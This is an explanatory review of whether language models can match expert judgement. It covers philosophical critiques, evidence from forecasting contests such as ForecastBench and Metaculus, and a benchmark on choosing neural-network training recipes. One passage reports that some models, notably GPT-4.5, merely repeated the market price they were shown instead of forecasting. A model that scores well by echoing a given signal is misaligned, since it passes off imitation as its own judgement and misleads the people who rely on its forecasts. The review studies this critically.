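Felin and Holweg imagine a language model in 1633, trained on everything written up to then. It would label as delusional Galileo's claim that the Earth goes round the sun, because centuries of texts put the Earth at the centre. It would be more likely to endorse the astrology of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, whose astrological writings were popular with educated readers.

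Felin and Holweg's longer example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued from data that it was impossible, since no bird heavier than 50 pounds could fly. Lord Kelvin, then president of the Royal Society, agreed. In 1903 Samuel Langley's flying machine failed in front of a crowd, and the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew nine weeks later. According to Felin and Holweg, the brothers succeeded because they had identified the right problems (lift, propulsion and steering), so they knew what data to collect.

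In the debate *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), the strategy scholar Felipe Csaszar replies that people also learn only from past experience. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School adds that the Wright brothers drew on 30 years of earlier research and failure. He argues that most innovation recombines existing knowledge, and that a model can search through combinations far faster than a person.

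The examples are also awkward for a defence of expert judgement, because LeConte and Kelvin were experts, and so were most of the astronomers who rejected Galileo. A model that repeated their opinions would have closely matched the experts of the time. Felin and Holweg are comparing models with the rare person who was right when the experts were wrong, and they admit that they picked the flight example "opportunistically". Felin and Sako add the founders of Airbnb, whom investors and hotel experts dismissed, in *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?* These cases leave out the founders whom investors were right to dismiss, so they cannot show how often a belief held against the data turns out to be true.

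The broadest version of the claim, that a model can only restate what it has read, is out of date. De Neufville points out that language models now solve important open problems in mathematics, whose solutions are by definition not in the training data. Felin and Holweg allowed for something like this in a footnote, saying that future systems might replicate the kind of reasoning they describe.

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that models cannot make the leap to the new axioms from which a theory starts, although he accepts that they are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at proving theorems. His example is general relativity. When Einstein began work on it, experiments had confirmed a key assumption of Newton's theory to about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an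 undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would therefore have had almost nothing to correct.

Zahavy thinks that a current model, given Einstein's assumptions, could plausibly derive the rest of the theory and might even avoid the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. But he thinks Einstein found those assumptions by imagining physical situations, such as the way acceleration feels like gravity. This relates to the earlier argument about bodies. Zahavy proposes connecting language models to realistic simulations of the physical world, so even on his account, today's models lack a component that engineers might be able to add.

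To refute the argument, a model would have to reach a theory that the texts in its training data rejected and that later evidence confirmed. Some researchers have begun to build models for such a test. A team in Zurich has trained a series called Ranke-4B on books and newspapers up to cut-off dates between 1913 and 1946. Felin argues in the debate that these models only summarise the dominant beliefs of their time, though he gives no test scores. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes a larger model, Talkie, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930. That is about a fiftieth of what Felin and Holweg estimate for leading models in early 2024, so if Talkie failed to anticipate later physics, the cause could be a lack of training data. Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1930 would not be an adequate test, because what it learned from later texts still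 affects its answers.

Another option is to disguise the history. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave an open model with 20 billion parameters pairs of rival scientific accounts, such as Einstein's and Lorentz's, and asked which was the reinterpretation. The model was right 87 per cent of the time with the real names and 48 per cent with every name replaced, where guessing would give 50. Its success with the real names apparently came from memorized outcomes. This fits what Felin and Holweg would predict, but the test used one fairly small model and five episodes, two of them invented. The model also got the Einstein case right every time, even with the names replaced.

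Both kinds of test depend on history, but ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, has proposed one that does not. Researchers invent hidden rules and fictitious instruments, and the model has to discover the rules by designing experiments. If models did this well, it would count directly against the claim that only people can gather the evidence a theory calls for.

### Producing thoughts and checking them

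A 2025 essay on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI and reasoning, puts the weakness somewhere else. The author of *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* divides thinking into two parts. A thought generator works unconsciously and produces the ideas that pop into one's head. A thought assessor works consciously, for example when someone mulls over an idea and gradually sees that it is worse than it first seemed. From this the author argues:

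1. Difficult intellectual work needs both generation and assessment.
2. Language models have a generator, which is already better than a person's, but no part specialised for assessment.
3. They can still reason in steps by generating one step after another, but a single bad step can ruin the chain.
4. Original research takes a very large number of dependent steps, many of them hard to check.
5. AI that matches people at general intellectual work is therefore probably more than ten years away.

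So the author accepts that models have the part of thinking that most resembles expert intuition, and even calls their version of it superhuman. On this view, models lack something closer to the second half of Klein's model, in which the expert tries out an action in imagination.

The essay illustrates this with a puzzle about seven numbered cards in a circle. The task is to find numbers such that four cards in a row each have two neighbours that match each other, and the other three cards do not. Almost nobody sees an answer at once, but a few minutes' thought leads to 0-1-0-1-0-1-2. In April 2023, GPT-4 immediately guessed wrong. After an update that June, it wrote out its reasoning and was occasionally right. By early 2025, DeepSeek's models were checking their conclusions and starting again when a conclusion failed the check, and its reasoning model R1 solved the puzzle.

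The author expected this kind of progress to continue steadily, with models perhaps gaining one more reliable step every so many months. Human-level AI might then take about 15 years. The author presented these as guesses and acknowledged that reasoning in steps might be "a single trick", in which case progress would be very fast once models learned it. Two or three years would probably be enough to find out.

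Readers of the essay mostly objected to the forecast. One replied that the length of task models can complete was doubling every few months. If models could do half an hour of human mathematical work and this doubled every six months, they would reach 64 hours in three and a half years. Others doubted that the brain has a specialised assessor, or argued that AI companies would quickly fix the weakness once they identified it.

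In mathematics the objectors seem to have been right. Solving an important open problem takes far more than the four or so consecutive steps that the author credited to models in early 2025. But an assessor is easiest to replace in mathematics, because a program can check a formal proof. The author put hard-to-verify reasoning and the invention of new concepts in a separate, harder class. Choosing a research direction belongs in that class, so success at proofs is weaker evidence that models can do it well.

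Floridi and colleagues draw a similar division from the philosophy of science, between coming up with a hypothesis and testing it. They think models only do the first unless someone attaches another system to do the testing, and they regard that exception as proof of their point. But for anyone who wants a good judgement, it matters little whether the model or the attached system does the checking. Floridi and colleagues also cite tests in which models chose the best explanation of a story from a list, often at a near-human level, and choosing between explanations is a form of assessment.

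Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who took part in the debate on strategy, cites research that supports the critics. Models can be good at finding a small detail in a long text but surprisingly poor at noticing that something is missing.

A fair test would use work that no program can check. Researchers could plant mistakes in long arguments about history or policy and compare how many the models and the experts find. They could also see how often a model catches errors in its own drafts without outside correction. If models did as well as experts at both, it would be hard to argue that they cannot assess thoughts.

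### Concepts that are too coarse

A specialist can see at once that two infections or two contract clauses need different treatment, even when they look the same to most people. Some sceptics think that a model's concepts are too coarse to capture such differences, at least in the expert's own field. If so, the model will sometimes treat two cases as alike when an expert would separate them, and these are the cases where expert judgement is most valuable.

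Thane Ruthenis's essay *A Bear Case* (2025) predicted that language models would soon plateau. Ruthenis thought they did well only on problems that resembled their training data, or where the human user did the work of making the output useful. In online discussion of the essay, some commenters said models lacked what they called conceptual resolution, by analogy with the resolution of a picture. Professional research needs much more of it than answering questions about a document does.

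This would explain why people disagree so much about how good models are. An answer that blurs distinctions looks expert to someone who doesn't know the subject well enough to notice, but vague or slightly wrong to a specialist. It would also explain why a better model may seem no better to most users, since their questions never needed finer concepts.

Some signs of infection in newborns are the reverse of those in adults. A model with a single concept of "signs of infection", learned mostly from writing about adults, could sound knowledgeable and still be wrong about a newborn. Hullman cites a related weakness, which researchers call potemkin understanding, where models that can define a concept correctly sometimes fail to apply it to examples.

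Even if this is true, the difference is one of degree. The argument is consistent with concepts becoming finer as models improve, and some of the people who used the picture analogy in 2025 believed this was happening at a steady rate. They gave professional mathematics as an example of work that still needed more resolution than models had, but models have since solved open problems in mathematics. The argument is more plausible for fields with little written material, or where specialists pass on distinctions in person, but in those fields it is hard to separate from Polanyi's argument.

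This argument is fairly easy to test. Specialists could write pairs of cases that differ in one detail, which they consider decisive but an educated outsider would overlook. If the argument is right, models should do well on ordinary cases from the field and much worse on these pairs. If models were about as accurate on both, their concepts would be fine-grained enough for that field.

### Can analysis replace intuition?

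Even if all four arguments are correct, a model might still be as accurate as an expert by reaching the answer in another way. De Neufville now makes this case for forecasting, though a year earlier he thought that models could not compete with the best forecasters. He says human forecasters often use judgement in place of analysis that would take them too long, but a model does not have to, because it can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. It can also ground almost every part of a forecast in explicit analysis and base rates (how often similar things have happened before).

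His examples come from Preseen, an AI forecasting company he works with, so he is not a neutral observer. Its system read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia and followed Vatican newsletters for one about the Pope's travels. A human forecaster could do either but would rarely find it worth the time for a single question.

Meehl's findings support part of this, since calculation could replace the clinicians' intuition in most of the tasks he reviewed. Csaszar makes the same point about machines in general, noting that a dishwasher does not clean plates the way people do. He adds that game-playing programs can make up for fairly rough evaluations of positions by searching through billions of moves.

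Models may struggle when there is no obvious base rate to look up. In 1903, someone estimating the chance of powered flight could have counted failed attempts or, like LeConte, looked at the weight of birds. Both methods pointed to the wrong answer. A system that could study every failed flying machine in half an hour might well have agreed with the *New York Times* that powered flight was a long way off. Deciding which past cases are relevant is itself a judgement, and Felin and Holweg quote Polanyi's remark that "things are not labeled evidence in nature".

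Analysis can still help with a new question that breaks down into familiar parts. Nobody had a base rate for aeroplanes, but the Wrights could study lift, propulsion and steering separately. Once somebody had found the right parts, a model could do much of the work of studying them. It could also propose many ways of dividing the problem, but it would need a way to tell which were good. The result of the game provides this in chess, but Csaszar concedes that business strategy usually has no such signal, and he regards this as the main obstacle to progress.

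He wants researchers to create the signal by scoring predictions. He and two colleagues did this in a tournament on Kickstarter projects, described in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026). The projects were still raising money, so nobody could look up their outcomes. Unlike a company's decision to enter an entirely new market, though, Kickstarter projects have thousands of predecessors. The introductory essay to a journal issue on the subject, also called *Can AI Do Strategy?*, predicts that AI will take over strategic work first where its performance is easiest to measure, rather than where the reasoning is deepest.

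There is some evidence that relying on past patterns can be a weakness in a field that rewards novelty. Felin cites Bonelli's study of venture capitalists who adopted machine learning and other predictive tools. They invested more in companies that resembled earlier successes, and were less likely to back the unusual ones that became very large successes. These tools were not necessarily language models researching each company in depth, so the result may not apply to the systems de Neufville describes. Felin also cites a finding that disagreement among judges was the best predictor of a start-up's success. He takes this as a sign that human idiosyncrasy is valuable, but a program could measure the disagreement and use it as a variable.

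Some judgements leave no time for analysis or nothing to analyse. The officer in the basement fire had less than a minute, and no database recorded the silence that worried him. Most professional judgements are less extreme. A doctor with an odd combination of symptoms, or a scientist choosing a project, has some precedents, but none that fits exactly. A model can collect those precedents more thoroughly than the doctor or the scientist can, but it then has to judge how far each one applies. De Neufville himself notes that AI forecasters sometimes miss connections that other forecasters make.

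## Have models caught up with the best human forecasters?

Forecasting lets researchers compare models and experts on accuracy instead of agreement, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. The result depends heavily on which experts they choose. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting checkable predictions from specialists in politics and economics. The specialists did no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts, as Tim Harford recalls in a September 2026 newspaper column on AI forecasting. Tetlock later identified a small group who did much better, whom he called superforecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) cites a study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

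By late 2026, the best AI systems were roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or a few months. But the systems do a lot of research before they answer, and there is little evidence about other kinds of questions.

### How ForecastBench scores a forecast

In July 2026, Tetlock's Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably caught up with the best human forecasters. The announcement, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, is based on a test that the institute runs continuously. The research group Epoch AI points out that no model can have seen the answers in training, because every question is about something that hasn't happened yet.

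Half of the 500 questions in each round are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates and public statistics such as share prices, economic series and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which come from four platforms where people bet on or predict events. The institute regards market questions as the better test of human-like skill, since they often concern one-off events. Dataset questions mostly involve looking up figures and working out base rates, which models are well suited to.

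Entrants answer different questions at different times, so the institute corrects their Brier scores for difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026) explains the correction for market questions using the institute's published code. The code subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecast was due from the forecaster's score on the same question. Suppose the market price implies a 30 per cent chance of an event, a forecaster gives it 20 per cent, and it does not happen. The market scores 0.09 and the forecaster 0.04, so the adjusted score is −0.05, and a score below zero means the forecaster beat the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how other entrants did.

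The institute then converts the result into a Brier Index. It adds back the average difficulty of the questions, takes the square root, subtracts that from 1 and multiplies by 100. A perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores about 50. An entrant's overall score is the average of the dataset and market scores.

In July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions and clearly beat the best model of the time. The institute has compared every later system with those same forecasts. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. On these, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, and the difference gives them an adjusted score of −0.0173. Those 57 questions count for half of their overall score.

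### The July 2026 announcement

The highest-ranked AI system came from Cassi AI, a British start-up. The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the system's accuracy differed from the superforecasters' and got a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least this large about 41 per cent of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All four are above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the tests don't rule out equal accuracy, but they don't establish it either.

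On market questions alone, Cassi's system and an anonymous entry ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI had done before. On dataset questions, AI had matched the superforecasters in May, and 17 submissions ranked above them by July on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only those questions. Preliminary rankings can reverse. Four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March 2026, but three of them had fallen back below by mid-April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*.

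The institute cautions that it last collected superforecasts in 2024, and that the statistical link between those forecasts and today's questions becomes less reliable with time. It also warns that the rankings may shift as more questions resolve. Many of the 95 per cent intervals overlap substantially, so the institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with a lead for AI. The September figures are also consistent with parity, with Harford giving overall scores of 68.9 for superforecasters and 68.8 for the best specialised AI. The general public scored 62.8 and ordinary language models just over 61.

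Changes in leaderboard scores over time are easy to misread. In April the superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. In August they trailed Cassi by 75.6 to 76.6, although their forecasts were the same ones from 2024. Dominus shows that their index fell because the average difficulty used to calculate it rose by 37 per cent. The AI improvement was still real. In April an entrant who submitted the market price on the due date would have scored about 76.3, slightly more than the best AI. By August the same strategy would have scored 72.3, more than four points below Cassi.

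### Old forecasts from people working alone

The sharpest criticism came from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a commercial interest in the answer. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the institute compared AI systems that keep improving with "a snapshot, not a live competitor".

The age of the forecasts is not a problem in itself, because an adjusted market score compares each forecast with the market price from the same date. Comparing old scores with new ones could still mislead if markets have become harder or easier to beat, or if the superforecasters got a favourable mix of questions. Forecasters do best against the market when its price is near 50 per cent, so a group with many such questions would look better than it was. Dominus corrected for this, and the superforecasters' score moved only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The correction does not cover dataset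 questions. Good Judgment also complains that developers now know where those questions come from and can build systems for them, while the superforecasters answered them without preparation.

The small number of questions is a bigger worry than their age. With only 57 resolved market questions, the 95 per cent interval for the superforecasters' score runs from −0.0354, about twice their measured edge over the market, to −0.0016, almost no edge. A system that matched the middle of that range could still be noticeably better or worse than the superforecasters.

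New human forecasts would help with both problems. The institute promised a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but no results seem to have come out by early December. Good Judgment also objects to the old design, in which superforecasters had to answer many questions quickly, mostly alone, and with little chance to update their forecasts. It expects little from the new round if it repeats that design. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams, and in randomised trials from Tetlock's earlier research, teams consistently beat individuals. Around eight people answered each ForecastBench question, while a basic job at Good Judgment involves at least 16.

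A reader of the institute's 2025 update, *How well can large language models predict the future*, thought the comparison was instead unfair to the models. The human score is the median of a crowd, which usually beats a typical member of the crowd, and the institute was comparing it with a single model. This matters less for Cassi, whose system also combines several models. The superforecaster baseline therefore falls between one good forecaster and a full team. Good Judgment is probably right that a full team would have done better, but ForecastBench can't show by how much.

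### Live contests against professionals

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests that avoid much of this trouble because people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) describes a contest from the first months of that year. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their track records and clear explanations of their reasoning, answered 99 questions. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The AI entrants, which Metaculus calls bots, could not see the forecasts or discussion. Metaculus picked a team of ten bots based on their results on other questions, so that luck on the 99 would not affect the selection. It then combined each team's forecasts for each question into one, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

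If the bot team gave probability *b* to what actually happened and the professionals gave it probability *p*, the bots' score on the question is

100 × ln(*b* / *p*)

A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. If the professionals gave an event an 80 per cent chance and it happens, the bots score about −21 if they gave it 65 per cent and about −1.3 if they gave it 79 per cent. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the averages for all six contests with professionals.

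| Contest | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots showed no sign of gaining in the first four contests, but most of the gap then disappeared within a year. This change is unlikely to be luck, because the 95 per cent intervals for Q2 2025 (−28.63 to −11.41) and spring 2026 (−4.87 to 2.37) do not overlap. The further gain in summer could not be distinguished from chance (p = 0.784), and neither could the professionals' remaining lead (p = 0.935). Metaculus did not publish the spring results until September 2026, so when Good Judgment published its criticism in July, it could still cite Metaculus's professionals as leading "by a large margin".

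The best individual human forecasters have done better against the bots than the team scores suggest. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. In summer, four did, and professionals took six of the top ten places. Luck affects individual rankings more than team scores, but bots also gain from being combined into a team. In spring, the leading bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because the extra bots were weaker, and all 274 bots together scored −12.08 in summer.

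AI systems also came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to the public, Hindustan Times reports. It was the first time an AI had won. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning system, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat entries from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

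A high place in the Cup is easier to get than it sounds. The points go to whoever stays closest to the right answer for longest, which favours entrants who answer every question and keep updating their forecasts, and many people do neither. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup, but also 37th among the 51 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Diligence could have helped the entrants that came first and second, though it would hardly have been enough alone. The human entrants are also not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and de Neufville compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. The contests with professionals are stronger evidence for parity.

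### The choice of questions

Good Judgment also argues that ForecastBench uses the wrong questions. Good Judgment's own topics come from decision-makers, who want to know about new geopolitical situations and risks for which there is little data. The institute's examples of market questions included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment considers these to be effectively dataset questions, because forecasters can largely answer them from sports and climate records.

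Dominus found another weakness in the market questions. On half of them, the market price was already within five percentage points of 0 or 100 before anyone made a forecast, so forecasters had little room to show skill.

Metaculus's questions are more varied. Some could come from a database, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Others depend on what a few people decide, such as whether the US government would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Some ask for a number or a choice among several options, which ForecastBench does not. In spring the bots were 3.47 points ahead of the professionals on questions that asked for a number, but 2.51 behind on yes-or-no questions and 5.02 behind on multiple choice. A year earlier they had been at least 14 points behind on all three. Metaculus warns against reading much into these figures, partly because only nine of the questions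 were multiple choice. Still, the bots' recent success extends beyond questions drawn from databases.

None of this tests the work that Good Judgment does for its clients. The company says it has not found language models to be as good as superforecasters at this work, but it gives no figures and calls the sample small. It also points to the skill of working out what to ask, which every contest leaves out. When it had models draft questions on complex topics, the drafts relied on data that did not exist, had ambiguous rules for settling the answer, and missed the political context that would have made them useful. People wrote the questions, or the templates for them, in all the tests described here.

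### Are the systems copying the market?

Entrants on ForecastBench's main leaderboard can see a market price for each market question, so a model could get a respectable score by repeating that price without forecasting anything. The institute found that some did. Forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated 0.994 with the prices it had been shown, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave the exact price. Good Judgment complained that the July announcement left this out and that nobody had checked whether the top systems were doing the same.

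In August 2026, Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by only copying the market price. Copying the price shown to entrants, which is ten days old by the time forecasts are due, would have scored 70.9 on the market index that month. Copying the price on the due date would have scored 72.3. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6, so Cassi did better than it would have by copying either price.

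Three-quarters of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no higher than they would have by copying the market price they were shown. In a stricter test, Dominus compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market's accuracy and found that 442 were significantly worse. That count slightly overstates how badly they did, because the test used the price on the due date, which was more recent than the one entrants were shown. An entrant who copied the older price exactly would also tend to score slightly worse than the market.

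No entry was demonstrably better than the market after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. With 527 tests, a few forecasters will look good by luck, so each result needs stronger evidence. Without the correction, Cassi and the superforecasters both beat the market (p = 0.004 and 0.017, respectively). Dominus argues that these two can be considered separately because other people had named them before the analysis began. This is a good argument for the superforecasters, who were the point of comparison from the start, but a weaker one for Cassi, because the institute singled it out for its high rank, which came largely from the same questions. Cassi's edge over the market may be real, but its p-value probably overstates the evidence.

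Ordinary language models depend heavily on the market price. The institute runs its own set of models on the same questions with and without the price. The typical score was 68.1 with it and 51.5 without, hardly better than answering 50 per cent every time. (These runs go back to 2024, so they include models that are now old.) In a June 2026 preprint, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, Vaticinus Research also found that leading models added close to nothing to what the price already contained, and that larger models did no better. The superforecasters added at least ten times as much as the models did.

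But people use market prices too. The superforecasters saw the same kind of price in 2024, and one explained a forecast by writing that the market's 36 per cent was "about right". Starting from the price is sensible, and the skill is in knowing when to adjust it and by how much.

The *Financial Times* compared forecasts by an AI system, the market and superforecasters of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI did about as well as the market, and its written explanations showed that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters did better than both. The Fed cut rates at its September 2025 meeting. Beforehand, superforecasters had put the chance of a cut at 100 per cent, while the market put it in the low nineties and the AI at times put it below 90.

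This is thin evidence, since the Federal Reserve normally sets rates eight times a year and the test can cover little more than a dozen decisions. The extra confidence also improved the score only slightly. When the event happens, a forecast of 92 per cent has a Brier score of 0.0064, while a forecast of 100 per cent scores zero, the best possible. If the Fed had held rates, the forecast of 100 per cent would have scored 1, the worst possible. Good Judgment concludes that an AI anchored to market trackers must move whenever the market moves, but in its own example the AI's forecast departed from the market's, though in the wrong direction.

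Real bets are a more direct test, because a bettor makes money over time only by disagreeing with the price and being right. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, a company, let its AI bet where its estimates differed from the market price, and that a $100,000 portfolio on the prediction market Kalshi grew by 6 per cent between June and September 2026. A developer at Preseen, the company de Neufville works with, turned $35 into $1.94 million on the same site in seven months. The press covers such cases because the bettors won, so they don't show how AI bettors do on average, but they make it hard to believe that every system only repeats the price.

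### What an AI forecaster does before it answers

The systems that compete with superforecasters are language models inside elaborate scaffolds. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, retrieves recent material and filters it for relevance. Several models then make forecasts, and another analyses their reasoning and settles on a final number. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 bot tournament, runs several research services in parallel, has a model read screenshots of the web pages that will settle a question, and combines the results of repeated runs. Mantic, another British start-up, gives its system paywalled data. Preseen is trying to score news pundits on their past predictions to decide which of them to use.

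Even the simple bots that Metaculus runs for comparison do much more than give a quick answer. Each one searches the news, then follows a prompt of about 30 lines to consider how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how the answer could turn out to be yes or no. It does this five times and combines the forecasts. Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight did better at the higher one. GPT-5.1's average score among the bots rose from 4.56 to 11.32.

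The scaffold has become more important over time. In Q2 2025 one of these simple bots came second out of 96 in the bot tournament, but in spring 2026 the best of them came 18th out of 173. Better models also helped, since the leading bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey all used GPT-5.2 or later. A scaffold's advantage may not last long. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post based partly on talks with the Forecasting Research Institute, puts general-purpose models only about six months behind specialised systems.

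Developers can also have an AI forecaster practice on past events, which people cannot do once they know the outcomes. They can show it only what was known on some past date, have it forecast what happened next, change its instructions or data, and run the same questions again. In a short time, they can collect years' worth of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein considered necessary for skilled intuition. The lessons may end up in the scaffold rather than the model, but they improve the forecasts either way.

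For these reasons, parity in forecasting accuracy is weak evidence about whether models can make intuition-like inferences. Superforecasters also do research, so they don't rely purely on intuition either. On ForecastBench, though, they had to answer many questions in a short time, so they probably relied more on quick judgement than the systems that caught up with them. Machine forecasts are also far cheaper. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from a team of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes about ten minutes.

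### Conditional and long-range questions

In most contests, forecasters predict whether something will happen, but people making decisions often need to know what would happen under each option. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another occurs, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. Contests seldom include conditional questions, partly because a forecast cannot be scored if its condition is never met.

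The institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten in 2026 believed that AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average intelligent person. They expected gradual improvement, and the institute is preparing a new test. Cassi's team disagrees, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461* reports that the company is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions. The sales show demand, but the forecasts still need to be scored against outcomes.

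Even with a perfect conditional forecast, a decision-maker may not know what to do. If a bad economy makes voters turn to the Democrats and then continues after the election, a Democratic victory will be correlated with a bad economy without causing it. To separate correlation from causation, a forecaster has to account for the economy before the vote and anything else that affects both the vote and what follows. Ten such factors, each either present or absent, give 1,024 combinations. No human team would forecast them all, but an AI system could, so machines may end up better than people at this task. One company already offers something like this, though no study has measured how well it works.

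Causal forecasts are hard to test because history runs only once. The institute's researchers are therefore using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, which shows directly what the decision caused. The game might show how much accuracy a system loses when it moves from ordinary questions to conditional and causal ones, though success in it would not prove that the system can make such forecasts about a real economy.

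Superforecasters and AI forecasters have both repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would advance. In summer 2026 both gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it then solved one. A single miss proves little, since events with a 5 per cent chance should happen one time in 20, but most of the errors have been underestimates. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the usual method, which starts from past frequencies and adjusts slightly, may work badly for this subject. Felin and Holweg similarly criticise prediction from past data in general, but here the best human forecasters made the same mistake as the AI forecasters.

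People most often claim an advantage over models in long-range forecasting, where such claims are hardest to check. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, even though his company sells AI forecasts. He admits that competent AI forecasters have not existed for long enough to test this properly. ForecastBench includes questions that look up to ten years ahead, but most of its resolved questions have short horizons, and the Metaculus Cup lasts about four months. Kahneman and Klein doubted that anyone could develop real skill at long-range political forecasting, so any human advantage there may be small.

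Researchers could get an answer sooner by asking an AI that knows nothing of recent decades to forecast them. Models trained only on old texts, such as Talkie, come close to this, but there is no group of superforecasters from 1930 to compare them with.

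## Can models tell which research will succeed?

Many machine-learning experiments finish within minutes, so predictions about them can be checked much sooner than long-term forecasts. Researchers can ask a model which of several experiments will work best, run them all, and see whether it was right. This tests research taste, the ability to judge which questions, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing before the results are known.

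### Picking the best of three recipes

*ArchitectureIQ*, the September 2026 benchmark on how neural networks train, tests a narrow part of research taste. Each of its 500 questions describes a small artificial dataset and three recipes for training a neural network on it. In some questions, the data are points on two intertwined spirals, and the network has to learn which spiral each point lies on. The recipes may differ in architecture (such as the network's type, width or depth), optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training), or both. The test-taker reads the recipes in words and code, then predicts which will do best on data the network has not seen. Because the datasets are artificial, nobody can answer by remembering a published result.

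To determine the answer to each question, the researchers trained every recipe ten times from different random starting points. They kept a question only if the winning recipe's worst run beat every run of both rivals. Luck in training therefore hardly affects the answers, but the test also leaves out the close calls that researchers have to make.

The two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, got about 76 per cent right, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Ten machine-learning researchers each answered 50 of the questions. The best scored 66 per cent, and the average was 51 per cent. Jev scored 56.8 per cent, so this skill does not depend entirely on written reasoning.

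The models' lead came from questions about optimizers, where the top models scored 85 to 87 per cent and the best researcher scored 75. When only the architecture differed, the top two models scored 58 and 61 per cent and the best researcher scored about 65, though on only 22 questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 38 per cent on the architecture questions, hardly better than guessing. GPT-4o, a much older model, scored 52.

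Raw accuracy on a three-choice test includes points that anyone gets by luck. The researchers remove these by supposing that a test-taker knows the answer to a share *a* of the questions and guesses on the rest. With *k* choices, the accuracy is then

acc(*k*) = *a* + (1 − *a*)/*k*

With three choices, an accuracy of 76 per cent gives *a* = 0.64, and 66 per cent gives *a* = 0.49. The gap between the best models and the best researcher is therefore 15 points in knowledge, compared with 10 in accuracy. The formula closely fitted the results of four models on versions of the test with two, three, five and ten choices. The formula is a simplification, because someone may rule out one recipe but be unsure which of the other two is right.

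### Judging the recipe without the data

Ten solved examples, like extra reasoning, did little to improve the models' answers on *ArchitectureIQ*. Claude Opus 5 scored 70 per cent on a sample of questions both with and without the examples.

A further test suggests that the models rely mainly on the recipes and take little account of the data. The researchers made pairs of questions with the same three recipes but different data, such as spirals with three turns in one question and a single turn in the other. They kept 52 pairs in which the change of data changed the winner. Four models changed their answer in only 6 to 23 per cent of these pairs. Someone who ignored the data and picked the same recipe in both questions could be right at most half the time, and the models were right 46 to 50 per cent of the time. In pairs where the same recipe won on both datasets, they were right 81 to 95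 per cent of the time.

So the models can tell which recipes usually work, but they mostly miss cases where the data require a different one. Klein's fire officer did notice when the situation stopped fitting the usual pattern. The published results for these pairs cover only models, so human researchers might have the same weakness.

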